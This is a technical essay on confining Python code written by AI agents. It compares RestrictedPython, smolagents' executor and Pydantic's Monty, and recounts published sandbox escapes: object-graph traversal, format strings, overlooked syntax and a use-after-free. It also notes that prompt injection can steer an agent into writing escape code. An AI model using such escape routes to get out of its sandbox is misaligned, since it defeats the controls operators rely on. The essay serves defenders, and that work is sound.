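Guards allow much finer control than a list of imports. The application could let the program read an event's title and start time but not its guest list, or allow changes to draft events only. Guards can also redirect an operation instead of refusing it. For instance, printed text goes to a collector that the application provides rather than to the screen.

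The application's developer writes the guards' rules, and RestrictedPython describes itself as providing only "the raw material". It does include a default guard for reading attributes, which blocks names that begin with an underscore. Python uses such names for an object's internal links, including the link to its class, and a program can follow them from a harmless value to the workings of the interpreter. The default guard also blocks the `format` method of strings. A format string can contain attribute names, which the rewriter treats as ordinary text, so those lookups would bypass the guard.

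The developer has to connect this guard. Several examples in the documentation use Python's plain `getattr` function as the guard, which doesn't block any attribute access. That keeps the examples short, but anyone who copies them gets rewritten code without the protection the rewriting was meant to provide.

Forgetting a guard is usually safe because the code that needs it fails. A loop, for example, fails if the application hasn't defined the `_getiter_` guard. Forgetting to limit the built-in functions is dangerous because, as RestrictedPython's *Basic usage* explains, the compiled code still runs against Python's full library unless the application passes `exec` a reduced set of names. A call to `open` reads no attribute and changes no object, so the rewriter leaves it as it is. The call then opens the file, unless the application has passed the predefined set `safe_builtins`, in which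 case Python reports that the name `open` doesn't exist.

*EffGen* (2026) describes a framework for agents that run on small models. The framework restricts Python by removing the built-in functions from the namespace, the table of names that a program can see. Python's `exec` restores the full set of built-ins if the namespace has no entry for them, so any application that restricts Python this way has to supply a reduced entry instead of deleting the existing one. The framework also sets time and memory limits, but *EffGen* still recommends a Docker container in production.

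A program may also be able to change objects that the application shares with it. RestrictedPython's stock write guard, `full_write_guard`, stops a program from changing the attributes of most objects but lets it edit lists and dictionaries. In RestrictedPython's example, a program corrects a number in a list, which also changes the application's data because both use the same list. If the calendar application passed in its working list of appointments, a program could delete entries from it without breaking any rule, so the application should pass a copy.

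The guards also work only if a program can't replace them with its own functions. RestrictedPython rejects programs that try to define anything with the guards' names. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) describes a gap in this rule that version 8.3.0 closed. RestrictedPython's developers, like Hugging Face's, don't claim to offer a complete defense. They describe RestrictedPython as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment" but a help in building one. They also support only CPython, because they can't guarantee the restrictions on other implementations of Python.

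RestrictedPython should run long calculations much faster than LocalPythonExecutor. Python executes RestrictedPython's output directly and calls a guard only at sensitive operations, whereas LocalPythonExecutor uses Python code to interpret every step. But RestrictedPython has no step-by-step loop in which to count operations, so the application must find its own way to stop a program that never ends. For an agent that writes twenty-line scripts and spends most of its time waiting for tools, the speed difference hardly matters, and LocalPythonExecutor's built-in limits are probably more useful.

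A developer can also combine the two methods. *STELP* (2026) describes a system that checks a program's syntax tree against a configurable policy, then transforms the code before running it. The policy might block all outside packages for one application and only network functions for another. The developer also lists the available tools, which helps the system handle calls to tools the model has invented. In the paper's example, a program for booking a flight contains both an invented tool and an endless loop. When a check fails, the system keeps a detailed log for preparing feedback. Catching an invented tool early is useful even if nobody is attacking, since LocalPythonExecutor would raise an error only on reaching that line, perhaps after the program had paid for the flight.

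### Python's own restricted mode: rexec and Bastion

For years, Python's standard library included a restricted mode. Python's *Restricted Execution* describes how trusted code, called the supervisor, creates a "padded cell" with limited permissions and runs untrusted code inside it. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used this mode to run small programs from web pages.

The `rexec` module created the restricted environment. According to Python's *rexec*, it had an allowlist of 18 built-in modules and replaced the functions for importing modules and opening files with versions that the supervisor could redefine. By default, a program could open any file for reading but none for writing. Most other built-in functions stayed available because "by far the majority" were considered harmless. The module set no limit on memory or processor time.

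The companion module, `Bastion`, protected objects that the supervisor shared. According to Python's *Bastion*, the module wrapped an object and passed the name of each requested attribute to a filter function, which approved or refused it. The default filter refused names that began with an underscore. RestrictedPython's default attribute guard applies the same rule today.

Python 2.2 opened much bigger security holes than those known in older versions. It unified Python's built-in types with the classes that programmers define, which gave programs new ways to inspect objects and move from one to another, and nobody had added matching restrictions to `rexec`. In January 2003, Python's creator announced in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (van Rossum, 2003) that both modules would be disabled because they had serious security problems that the developers lacked the resources to fix. He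 told anyone using them on anonymously submitted code to stop at once.

In *new features for 2.3?*, an email exchange from the same period, Van Rossum still wanted a restricted mode, even an imperfect one, and blamed the delay mostly on "lack of brain cycles". But nobody repaired the modules, and Python 3 dropped them.

The restrictions in `rexec` were adequate for one version of Python but became inadequate when the next version gave ordinary objects new abilities, a change that had nothing to do with security. LocalPythonExecutor is less exposed to new syntax because it rejects any operation its developers haven't defined, but new attributes on existing objects can still cause trouble for it, as they did for `rexec`.

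### Stinner's pysandbox

The best-known attempt at a replacement was pysandbox, by the CPython developer Victor Stinner. In 2010 a programmer called Tav wrote a small sandbox and publicly challenged Python's core developers to break it, which they quickly did. Stinner thought the idea was worth saving, so he added more protections and released the result as pysandbox 1.0 that June, hoping it would eventually become part of CPython.

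pysandbox ran untrusted code in a new, empty namespace inside the ordinary interpreter, with an allowlist for built-in functions and a blocklist for object attributes (Stinner, *Python jails*, 2011). In *Add a frozendict builtin type* (2012), Stinner acknowledged that any omission from the blocklist would be a vulnerability.

The sandbox's protections repeatedly proved incomplete. Three months after the first release, somebody found that untrusted code could alter the table of built-in functions the sandbox depended on. Stinner then blocked common dictionary operations, including deleting an entry, and soon had to block another route to the same table. Later Stinner removed the time limit because it had no effect on long calculations inside functions written in C. In a 2013 security contest, participants found two more holes in less than a day. One allowed an error message to quote lines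 from any file on the disk. The other let untrusted code reach trusted code through Python's records of which function called which.

Stinner fixed both holes but then abandoned pysandbox. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013), he told the other Python developers that a sandbox inside CPython was the wrong design. Python has too many features that let a program examine itself, and a single bug in any of them compromises the whole sandbox. A security product should also be small enough to audit, but pysandbox depended on all of CPython, and just two of CPython's source directories contained more than 126,000 lines of C.

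The other complaint was that pysandbox had become useless. Each fix removed some ordinary feature of Python, and the protections worked only as a set, so users couldn't switch off the ones that got in their way. A program could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, and an application couldn't pass its own objects into the sandbox. Stinner thought pysandbox was impractical for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`.

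This second complaint matters less for AI agents, and a language too restrictive for a web developer in 2013 may work well for a calendar assistant. A model's script needs working dictionaries, which LocalPythonExecutor provides, but it can usually receive plain text and numbers instead of the application's own objects.

The security argument is much harder to answer. LocalPythonExecutor has the advantage that it can check every step of a program, whereas pysandbox ran the program's bytecode directly. But it also gives the program real CPython objects and depends on the code behind them. When another developer proposed a sandbox inside CPython in 2016, Stinner replied that even a tiny set of visible names exposes a huge amount of code, in a message that D'Aprano (2016) quotes in *Challenge*. The string type alone takes about 20,000 lines of C. Fijalkowski (2016), in *Challenge*, agreed and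 recalled failing to talk Stinner out of the same approach at the start.

Stinner's remedy was to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox, which Hugging Face now also recommends. A restricted interpreter can avoid CPython's 20,000 lines of string-handling code only if it implements strings itself.

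## How restricted Python has been escaped, and why the flaws recur

The escapes researchers have published since 2023 support Stinner's view that a sandbox inside CPython is the wrong design. They include escapes from LocalPythonExecutor, RestrictedPython and several agent products with their own checkers. Few needed a bug in Python. Usually the program reached a forbidden object from a permitted one through an ordinary feature that the checker's author had overlooked.

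Public databases give most reported flaws a CVE number and a severity score from 0 to 10. The table lists the main escapes from the two tools and one from Agenta, which used RestrictedPython in its platform for testing applications built on language models.

| Flaw | Tool | Cause | Affected versions | Severity | Fix | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | smolagents | allowed module exposes a forbidden one | before 1.17.0 | 7.6 to 10 | version 1.17.0 | 27 July 2025 |
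| CVE-2026-27952 | Agenta | allowed module exposes a forbidden one | before 0.48.1 | 8.8 | version 0.48.1 | 26 Feb. 2026 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | smolagents | incomplete check on special attributes | before 1.21.0 | 7.6 | version 1.21.0 | 3 Sept. 2025 |
| CVE-2026-4963 | smolagents | incomplete fix for CVE-2025-9959 | up to 1.25.0.dev0 | 6.3 | none listed in May 2026 | 27 March 2026 |
| CVE-2023-41039 | RestrictedPython | format strings | before 5.4, and 6.0 to 6.1 | 8.3 | versions 5.4 and 6.2 | 30 Aug. 2023 |
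| CVE-2026-76825 | RestrictedPython | format strings | before 8.4 | 8.4 | version 8.4 | 16 Sept. 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | RestrictedPython | syntax the checker missed | before 8.3 | 8.3 | version 8.3 | 8 July 2026 |
| CVE-2025-22153 | RestrictedPython | bug in CPython | 6.0 to 7.4 | 7.9 | version 8.0 | 23 Jan. 2025 |

The severity scores are rough. For the first flaw, OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives 7.6. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives 9.9, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives 10, though all three describe the flaw in almost the same words. The lowest score was calculated on the assumption that an attack needs some action by a user and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. The other two scores were calculated without either assumption.

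Three of the RestrictedPython scores are also based on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges, such as permission to write scripts for a website. That assumption often fails for an agent, because a stranger who plants text on a web page may get the model to write the script. So the same flaw could be more serious in an agent than its score indicates.

### Allowed modules that expose forbidden ones

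In CVE-2025-5120, an attacker could escape through modules and functions that smolagents had approved and run any code on the host. GitLab attributes the flaw to inadequate restrictions in the executor, despite checks before and during execution.

Hugging Face already knew about this kind of route, since its documentation for version 1.13 showed the executor blocking `random._os`. Researchers found the escape in version 1.14, so the executor evidently blocked that route but left at least one other open.

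Agenta let users score a model's answers with their own Python code. The code ran on the server, in the process that handled API requests, and the allowlist included `numpy`. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026), `numpy` exposed `inspect`, a standard module for examining running programs. A user's code could use `inspect` to reach modules the process had already loaded, and through them the functions that run operating-system commands. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27952* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8.

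RestrictedPython's default attribute guard would not have blocked the step from `numpy` to `inspect`. It rejects attribute names that begin with an underscore, such as `_os` in `random._os`, but `numpy` refers to `inspect` by its plain name. The underscore is only a convention for marking names as internal, and developers of a numerical library have no reason to treat it as a security measure.

Agenta's developers removed `numpy` from the list, which closed the route but took a useful library away from people writing scoring code. From version 0.60, they replaced the RestrictedPython sandbox with a different way of running the code.

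### Special attributes, and fixes that miss a case

Python's special attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores, hold an object's internal links. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) reports that smolagents checked these attributes incompletely, so a program could use them to escape the executor. An attacker must first use prompt injection to get the agent to write such a program, which is not very hard if the agent browses the web.

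Version 1.21.0 fixed the reported route. Six months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) described the fix as incomplete and named three functions in the executor that still had the problem. They handle function calls, `with` blocks, and updates such as `x += 1`. LocalPythonExecutor has separate code for each kind of operation, so a check in one place does not protect the others. Even for `x += 1`, Python calls a special method on `x`, an object that may come from the program itself.

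When GitLab published this entry, an exploit was already public, and Hugging Face had not replied to the person who reported the flaw. GitLab still listed no fix in May 2026. By then, Hugging Face was telling developers not to treat the executor as a security boundary, which may explain why the flaw got so little attention.

PraisonAI, a framework for teams of AI agents, has had more flaws of this kind. Its `execute_code` tool checks a model's program against a blocklist of attribute names, then runs it in a separate process. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026), published on 8 April, reports that this blocklist had 11 names, while the list for another mode of the same tool had more than 30. Because of the missing names, a program could get from a caught error to the interpreter's records of running functions, and from there to all the built-in functions. One of the holes that ended pysandbox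 in 2013 also used those records. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-39888* gives a severity of 9.9 and lists version 1.5.115 as the fix.

PraisonAI's developers also patched two other escapes, CVE-2026-34938 and CVE-2026-40158, which used different features of Python. On 29 May, GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) described a fourth, again with a severity of 9.9, that still worked after all three patches. One of the harmless functions that the tool left available linked to the module containing all the built-in functions, including the one that imports modules. Version 4.6.40 blocked this escape.

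The first flaw looks like carelessness, since the product already contained the longer list. The fourth is harder to blame on anyone, because its author would have had to know every link on every permitted function to avoid it.

### Format strings as a second language

Python's format strings contain a small language for looking up attributes, but RestrictedPython's rewriter treats it as ordinary text. For example, `"{event.title}"` inserts an event's title, and a longer field can follow several attributes in a row. Compiled C code performs these lookups without calling RestrictedPython's guards.

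Ronacher (2016), the creator of the Flask web framework, warned about this early and published a safer formatter for untrusted strings. Even that formatter relied on an undocumented part of Python's internals that had moved between releases.

Until 2023, RestrictedPython let anyone who controlled a format string read every object reachable through a series of lookups from the objects the program already had, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-41039* (2023). All known versions were vulnerable, and there was no workaround. Attackers could use the `format` and `format_map` methods of strings or the `Formatter` class in the standard `string` module.

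The `string` module was involved in two more flaws. GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a list of the library's known flaws, describes one of them, CVE-2024-47532, which leaked information through the module and through the error Python raises when an attribute is missing. Since Python 3.10, this error has included a reference to the object that lacked the attribute. RestrictedPython's developers had audited Python 3.10 in 2021 and found nothing that required action, according to RestrictedPython's *Changes*. They fixed the leak in RestrictedPython 7.3, in September 2024.

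CVE-2026-76825, published in September 2026, also involves `Formatter`. It affects applications that give restricted code the standard `string` module, the `Formatter` class or anything built from that class. RestrictedPython's guards don't check the class's lookups because they happen inside the standard library, which RestrictedPython never rewrites. `Formatter` can also return the objects it finds, whereas `format` returns only text that describes them. A program could therefore open files or run code of its own. The 2023 entry had already mentioned `Formatter`, so the earlier fix apparently covered the version of the module that RestrictedPython supplies but not one that an application supplies.

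Other agent products have repeated the mistake. In June 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) reported that PraisonAI's tool did not block the two formatting methods, so a program could read every attribute on the blocklist. The check for forbidden names did not prevent this because it examined the program's text, and a program can assemble a name while it runs. Only two of PraisonAI's three advertised layers of defense were active by default. The flaw scored 6.5 because it allowed reading but not writing, and version 1.6.59 fixed it.

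n8n, a workflow platform on which people also build AI agents, has a runner for Python code. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that an ordinary logged-in user could combine string formatting with exception handling to run unrestricted Python on the underlying system. The flaw became public on 18 January 2026. AhnLab's *N8n Security Update Advisory* lists the affected versions as 1.123.14 and earlier, 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.3.5, and 2.4.0 up to but not including 2.4.2.

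### Syntax the checker missed

CVE-2026-55830 let programs reuse the names of RestrictedPython's guards, despite a rule against it. The check covered ordinary parameters, parameters that collect extra arguments, and parameters that a caller must pass by name, but it missed positional-only parameters, which a caller must pass by position. A program could therefore give a positional-only parameter a guard's name and, inside that function, replace the guard with its own code.

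The damage from this bypass depends on the application. GitLab gives the example of an application that saves objects from the restricted program with `pickle`, a Python format that can run code when loaded. In that case, an attacker could extend the bypass to gain full control.

Python 3.8 introduced positional-only parameters in 2019, and RestrictedPython closed the resulting gap in its checks nearly seven years later. According to RestrictedPython's *Contributing*, the checker refuses any type of syntax-tree node for which nobody has written a method. But Python 3.8 added positional-only parameters as a new field on the node that already held a function's parameters. The checker already accepted that node, so the rule didn't block the new syntax.

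Python 3.15 introduced two more features that could bypass RestrictedPython's guards. RestrictedPython's *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15* describes lazy imports, which delay loading a module until the program uses it. They appear in the syntax tree as a new field on the ordinary import node, and at run time they go through a new built-in function instead of the one an application can guard. The second feature lets a program unpack several lists inside a single expression. It reuses existing syntax-tree nodes, and RestrictedPython compiled it without error, but the resulting code looped over the data without calling the loop guard.

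The developers caught both changes in their audit and blocked them. They also found that their list of forbidden attributes was missing three that belong to asynchronous generators, which Python has had since 2016. The developers didn't have to block the new built-in functions in Python 3.15, because RestrictedPython gives programs only the built-ins on its allowlist.

This kind of audit takes skill, and somebody has to repeat it for every Python release. Even tiny features can take years to settle. RestrictedPython's developers allowed the `...` expression in May 2019, withdrew it four months later because they weren't sure of its security implications, and allowed it again in May 2026.

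### A bug in CPython itself

CVE-2025-22153 arose from a bug in CPython rather than a gap in RestrictedPython's rules. Python 3.11 added the `try/except*` statement, which handles several errors at once, and RestrictedPython allowed it from version 6.0 in November 2022. CPython's implementation of the statement had a type confusion bug, so the interpreter could treat one kind of object as another and misread its memory. According to GCVE, CPython versions from 3.11 until 3.13.2 had the bug, and a program could use it to bypass RestrictedPython's restrictions.

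OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1874* (2026) records that RestrictedPython's developers thought Python should fix the bug, but they removed the statement in RestrictedPython 8.0 rather than wait for every Python version to be fixed. They said the statement was probably useless in restricted programs anyway. Older RestrictedPython releases had no workaround.

A checker can enforce its rules perfectly and still fail because of a memory error in code it relies on. Stinner pointed to this danger when he counted CPython's lines of C.

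### Python's objects as a connected graph

Apart from the CPython bug, these causes all come from the way Python connects its objects. The objects in a running Python process form a graph, in which an arrow leads from one object to another if a program can get from the first to the second in a single step, such as reading an attribute, taking an item from a list or calling a function. A restricted program starts with a few permitted objects and can reach any object that a path of arrows leads to. The restriction holds only if every path from a permitted object to a forbidden one has at least one blocked arrow.

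The example in Hugging Face's documentation, `random._os`, reaches the `os` module through a single reference from `random`, and a second reference leads from `os` to the function that runs system commands. Hugging Face permits importing `random` by default, so every program in the executor starts one reference away from `os`.

A developer can block the path from `random` to `os` in three ways. Leaving `random` off the list of allowed imports removes the starting point. RestrictedPython's attribute guard blocks the lookup of `random._os` because the attribute's name begins with an underscore. LocalPythonExecutor allows the lookup but rejects the result because `os` is on its list of dangerous modules. Each method still leaves other paths open. Other modules also import `os`, the underscore rule misses `numpy`'s `inspect`, and a check on results catches only the objects that someone has listed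 as dangerous.

Python has so many links between objects because its designers wanted programs to be able to examine themselves. Debuggers and testing tools depend on this. An object links to its class, a function written in Python links to the variables of the module that defined it, and a caught error links to the functions that were running when it occurred.

The calendar assistant's `get_events` is a function of this kind. If the application passes it directly to the restricted program, its links lead to the application's own variables, which may include the calendar token and every module the application has imported. A program that gets past the attribute checks could follow those links without importing anything, so even an empty import list isn't enough to prevent an escape.

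Adding a module to the allowlist exposes its objects and everything reachable from them. A developer who permits `numpy` for its arithmetic also unintentionally lets code reach any module that `numpy` imports. A new Python release can add references between existing objects, as version 3.10 did when it attached the object to `AttributeError`. It can also add syntax that follows an existing reference without calling the guard, as the unpacking syntax in version 3.15 would have done. Format strings also follow existing references without calling the guard.

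Nobody has a complete map of this graph, which depends on the Python version, the version of each installed package, and the objects the application passes in. An update to `numpy` could open a path even if the checker hasn't changed. The defender has to block every path because an attacker needs only one, and the attacker can test it privately on a copy of the same software.

The CPython bug fits this description only loosely. Type confusion can create a link between objects that the language doesn't define, so a researcher would not find it by studying Python's rules.

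A safe checker for Python may still be possible. A program limited to arithmetic on numbers, with no attributes, function calls or imports, has so few references between objects that a person could check them all. But a useful agent needs text, lists, dictionaries and host functions, and each of these gives the program access to more of CPython.

### Patches, shorter lists and outer isolation

Patching is the easiest response, and it is necessary for a published flaw, but for most of these causes a patch blocks one path and leaves the cause in place. PraisonAI's fourth escape got past the patches for the first three, and smolagents' fix for special attributes missed three functions. GCVE lists six numbered flaws from 2023 to 2026 in RestrictedPython, a library whose releases go back to 2004. People are probably looking harder, though the library could be getting worse. In either case, they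 are still finding new flaws.

A patch that adds a name to a blocklist stops one attribute, whereas a patch that replaces the blocklist with an allowlist also blocks names nobody has thought of yet. For Python 3.15, RestrictedPython had to change its list of forbidden attributes but not its short list of allowed built-ins. Fixing the CPython bug in the interpreter removes that cause completely but doesn't prevent other memory errors.

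Shortening an allowlist removes much more than a single escape route. Taking `numpy` out of Agenta's allowlist closed the reported route and also ended exposure to whatever else `numpy` imports. Williams likewise recommends narrow tools over extra imports for smolagents. The same principle applies to syntax and methods. If `try/except*` is disallowed, restricted code can't exploit a bug in that statement, and an application that withholds every formatting method and class doesn't have to secure the format-string language.

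The Plone web publishing system applies this strictly. According to Collective Ambidexterity's developer guide, *About RestrictedPython*, Plone's developers cannot vet the whole of Python's library, so they mark only a few modules as safe to import, among them `math`, `random` and `string`. Even so, code can reach `os` through `random`, and `string` contains `Formatter`. A short list makes attribute guarding manageable, but the guard is still necessary because code can reach the rest of the interpreter from an ordinary number or string.

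Isolating the interpreter in a container or virtual machine limits what an attacker gains from any of these causes, including undiscovered ones, though it removes none of them. The n8n flaw from January 2026 allows an unusually direct comparison because n8n could run Python in two modes. In internal mode, an escape could let an attacker take over the whole n8n installation. n8n's official Docker image uses external mode, in which the attacker's code ran in a separate container beside the main one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) reports that this significantly reduced the impact.

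A second escape from n8n's Python runner followed in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) reports that a user who could create or edit workflows could run any code in the runner's container. The flaw was still rated 8.5 for severity, and n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.48, 2.21.8 and 2.22.4. It is worth patching despite the container, because code running there may well be able to read the data that passes through it.

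Running a program in a separate process does not contain an escape if that process has the same rights as the application. PraisonAI ran its programs in a separate process, yet GitLab says the escape allowed any operating-system command to run on the host. The process kept the program's variables separate from the application's, but the operating system did not restrict what the process could do.

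Developers can also undo the isolation through what they send into the sandbox and what they accept back. In version 1.13, Hugging Face's simple set-up kept secrets out of the remote sandbox, but several agents working together had to run entirely inside it and call the model from there. The instructions for this second set-up pass the user's access token into the sandbox, where any program the model writes can read it.

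A sandboxed program can reach the host through the data it sends back if the host loads that data with `pickle`. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* includes a 2025 flaw in which smolagents' remote executor loaded untrusted `pickle` data, which let an attacker run code on the affected installation. In version 1.26.0, smolagents accepts only JSON by default, and Hugging Face warns developers to turn `pickle` back on only if they fully trust the remote environment.

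Python Wiki's *Sandboxed Python* sensibly bases security on the operating system and treats a language restriction such as RestrictedPython as an "accessory", useful where untrusted code has a strictly defined job. For the calendar assistant, that would mean running the program in a container that holds no token, with a short list of allowed imports to catch mistakes and make an attack harder.

A designer can also remove the forbidden objects instead of blocking the paths to them. This is hardly possible inside CPython, which normally loads `os` at startup. An interpreter with its own implementation of strings, lists and functions can leave such objects out. Monty does this, although researchers have found an escape from it too.

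## An interpreter that starts with no powers: Monty

In February 2026, Pydantic presented Monty, a Python interpreter it wrote in Rust. Monty doesn't use CPython's objects, so a program can't use a harmless object to reach the real `os` module. A program can import `os`, but Monty's version of that module can only pass requests to the host, which may refuse them.

According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, a Monty program with no extra permissions can't read a file or an environment variable, connect to a network, or start another program, because the interpreter has no code for these operations. It can't load compiled libraries such as Pandas either.

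All this protects the host only while Monty itself works correctly. An attacker who corrupts the interpreter's memory can use whatever rights the operating system gives Monty's process, as happened in April 2026.

### Two lines through Monty

Suppose the calendar assistant writes this program:

```python
forecast = get_weather("Mon")
print(forecast["precipitation"] < 1)
```

Monty turns a program's text into a syntax tree using the parser from Ruff, a tool that checks Python code for errors. Deeply nested code can make a parser use a lot of memory, so Monty first scans any program longer than 4 KiB for nesting.

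The developer can then type-check the program with ty, a type checker included in Monty. It compares the program with stubs, which are short declarations of what each host function accepts and returns. If the stub for `get_weather` requires text, ty rejects `get_weather(1)` before anything runs. If the stub also lists the fields of a forecast, ty should catch a program that asks for `rain` instead of `precipitation`. Rai's tests suggest that weaker models need this kind of help. In Pydantic's February measurements, type checking raised the time for a tiny program from 4.5 microseconds to 4.8 milliseconds, an increase no user would notice.

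Next, Monty compiles the tree into its own bytecode and starts running it. The first line calls `get_weather`, which the program never defined, so Monty stops there and gives the host the function's name and its argument, `"Mon"`.

The host runs the real `get_weather` with the application's full rights and sends back the forecast. Monty uses it as the call's return value, stores it in `forecast` and continues. The second line needs nothing from outside, so Monty runs it without stopping. Pydantic's *Suspend & Resume* explains that the host can also answer with an exception, or decline to handle a request for an operating-system service.

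The program can only name a host function and receive its result. It never holds the function itself, so it can't follow the function's links to the application's variables, which a program in CPython might be able to do. LocalPythonExecutor blocks `exec`, which runs text as code, but Monty can offer it because the new code has no more power than the program that called `exec`.

Pausing also lets the application log each request, refuse it or ask the user first. The host function must still check its arguments, since a function that fetches any address gives the program access to the whole internet.

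### Files, objects and the clock

Monty recognises `open`, so the opening example, `text = open("notes.txt").read()`, is a valid program. Monty pauses at the call to `open`, as it does when a program calls a host function, and a separate component handles the request. If the developer has provided no files, the call fails.

To let sandboxed code use files, a developer mounts a directory, giving it a virtual path such as `/data` inside the sandbox and choosing a type of access, such as read-only. Monty's file component opens the mounted directory once and looks up every later path relative to it. Pydantic says this prevents any step of the lookup from leading outside the directory, even if somebody swaps a directory halfway through. A simple file sandbox might instead compare each requested path with a list, which an attacker might get around with `..` (the parent directory) or a symbolic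 link (a file that redirects to another location).

A developer can also share one of the application's objects by wrapping it and listing the attributes and methods the program may use. In Pydantic's example, a bank account has an owner, a balance and two methods, `withdraw` and `close`. The developer lists everything except `close`, so the program can withdraw money but can't close the account. Nothing is listed by default, and choosing "all" still leaves out names that begin with an underscore.

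If a permitted method returns another object, the call fails unless the developer has also decided how to wrap that object. This rule addresses the weakness that broke Agenta's sandbox, where `numpy` exposed `inspect`. Imports are similarly restricted. A program can import only Monty's built-in modules, modules the developer supplies, and Python files it could already read, which Monty runs under the same restrictions. Monty never uses the host's import system.

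Monty gives a program two small powers by default: it can read the clock, and its random numbers are seeded from the operating system's source of randomness. Pydantic calls the clock a weak capability because it lets a program measure how long things take, and some attacks use these timings to infer hidden information. A developer can freeze the clock and fix the random seed.

### Saving a paused program

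Since a Monty program has no open files, network connections or threads of its own, its whole state is in the interpreter's memory. Pydantic's *Snapshots* explains that Monty can therefore save a paused program as bytes and resume it later, even on another machine. In February, Pydantic said a snapshot takes up less than 10 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes for a small virtual machine.

This is useful when a person has to approve an action. For example, the calendar assistant's program might call `send_invitation` in the evening. The host saves a snapshot of the paused program, so nothing has to keep running overnight, and asks the user for approval. When the user approves the next morning, the host loads the snapshot into a fresh session, sends the invitation and lets the program continue from the same point.

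However, a snapshot works only with the version of Monty that made it, so a developer who upgrades while approvals are pending must keep the old version available for them.

Snapshots also create a security risk, because Monty doesn't check whether anyone has altered them. A snapshot contains the program's resource limits and can request host functions, so anyone who can edit the stored bytes may be able to change the limits and the requests. Pydantic tells developers to use trusted storage or verify a cryptographic signature. An ordinary checksum stored beside the snapshot doesn't protect it, because an attacker can recalculate the checksum. Snapshots of hostile programs are acceptable if Monty wrote the bytes and nobody has changed them.

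### Limits on memory and time

Monty can reject an operation that needs too much memory before allocating the space. For example, `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters, so Monty raises an error instead. In *pydantic-monty investigation*, Willison (2026) had Claude Code test the limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion, and they worked as advertised.

Monty's limits on processor time and memory can be very tight because most scripts that call a few tools do little computing of their own. Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes* describes a hosted version that gives each run 50 milliseconds of processor time and each session 20 MiB of memory.

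Time limits are easier to get wrong. Monty's clock stops while the program waits for the host, so a slow host function doesn't use up the program's allowance. But a program could then spend hours calling a slow function without exceeding its limit, so a developer also has to cap the number of pauses and set a real-time deadline. A local installation has no such deadline by default.

Monty can check the clock only at certain points in a program, so a long operation between two checks may run past the time limit. If it does, the host can kill the process running the program, by default one second after the limit.

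A program that hits a limit may leave the interpreter's memory in an inconsistent state. Pydantic advises developers to discard the session, but Monty doesn't do this automatically. After a memory or time error, an agent's host should therefore start a new session, even though the model loses its earlier results. The more obvious response, showing the model the error and letting it try again with the same variables, would reuse memory that may be inconsistent.

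### How fast it starts

Pydantic's *Monty* compares its start-up time with that of several alternatives. The figures are Pydantic's own:

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands | Total | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monty | 0.80 ms | 0.40 ms | 1.20 ms | locally |
| Monty, commercial server | 1.70 ms | 4.90 ms | 6.60 ms | remotely |
| WASI / wasmtime | 16 ms | 180 ms | 200 ms | locally |
| Docker | 195 ms | 700 ms | 900 ms | locally |
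| Sandboxing service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms | 1,900 ms | remotely |
| Pyodide in Deno | 2,700 ms | 35 ms | 2,700 ms | locally |

WASI and Pyodide are two ways to run Python as WebAssembly.

The comparison favors Monty in two ways. Monty took a sandbox from a pool the application had already created, whereas the alternatives started from nothing. Monty also kept its session between commands, while the others had no lasting session in this test and repeated all the earlier commands each time, running 55 commands instead of ten. A developer can keep containers running with a Python session open inside them, as CodeAct did, so the gap in practice is probably smaller, though still large.

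For many agents, the difference in startup time hardly matters. Pydantic's weather task took 9.1 seconds with a code action. Starting a Docker container would add about 2% to that, and starting a sandbox at a remote service would add about 16%. Startup time matters more for an application that runs thousands of short scripts.

In February, Pydantic gave Monty's start-up time as 0.004 milliseconds. The current figure is about 200 times higher. The two measurements aren't quite alike, but most of the increase presumably comes from moving Monty out of the application's process, which Pydantic did for safety.

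### Round 1: escaped within 48 hours

Pydantic wrote in February that several people seemed to have tried hard to break out of Monty and that nobody had succeeded. On 20 April it offered $5,000 to anyone who could read a secret from a public server that ran whatever code people sent, with no protection except Monty. Pydantic said it would fix anything people found, and that if nobody found anything, Monty could lose its "experimental" label.

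Owen Kwan of the security company Veria Labs read the secret less than 48 hours after the launch. Pydantic reported that the round drew almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 IP addresses, and 65 claims for the bounty. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, another security company, earned $300 for finding a weakness in the server's virtual file system, though the weakness didn't expose the secret.

Kwan's escape depended on two faults in Monty. The first was in code that Rust's compiler could not check. Rust normally rejects a program that might use memory after freeing it, or change data while another part of the program is reading it. These rules are a poor fit for Python objects, which refer to each other freely, and one list operation may read one object while changing another. Rust has safe ways to handle this, but Pydantic's engineers found them slow and complicated. They wrote their own workaround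 in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer has to guarantee what the compiler can't check.

The other fault was in the garbage collector, which frees objects that a program no longer needs. Monty mainly does this by counting the references to each object and freeing it when the count reaches zero. The counts for two lists that contain each other never reach zero, so Monty also runs a collector that starts from a set of root objects, follows their references and frees whatever it can't reach. While Monty was sorting a list, the list was missing from the roots, so the collector could free it in the middle of the sort.

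An attacker could then put different data in the freed memory while the unsafe code still treated it as the list. This is called a use-after-free bug, and it can let an attacker run their own machine code. Machine code can make requests directly to the operating system, so Monty's lack of file and network operations would not stop it.

Either fault alone would have done much less damage. Pydantic thinks that without the unsafe code, the collector's mistake would almost certainly have caused only a crash or a wrong result. If the collector had worked correctly, the list would have stayed in memory and the unsafe code's assumption would have held.

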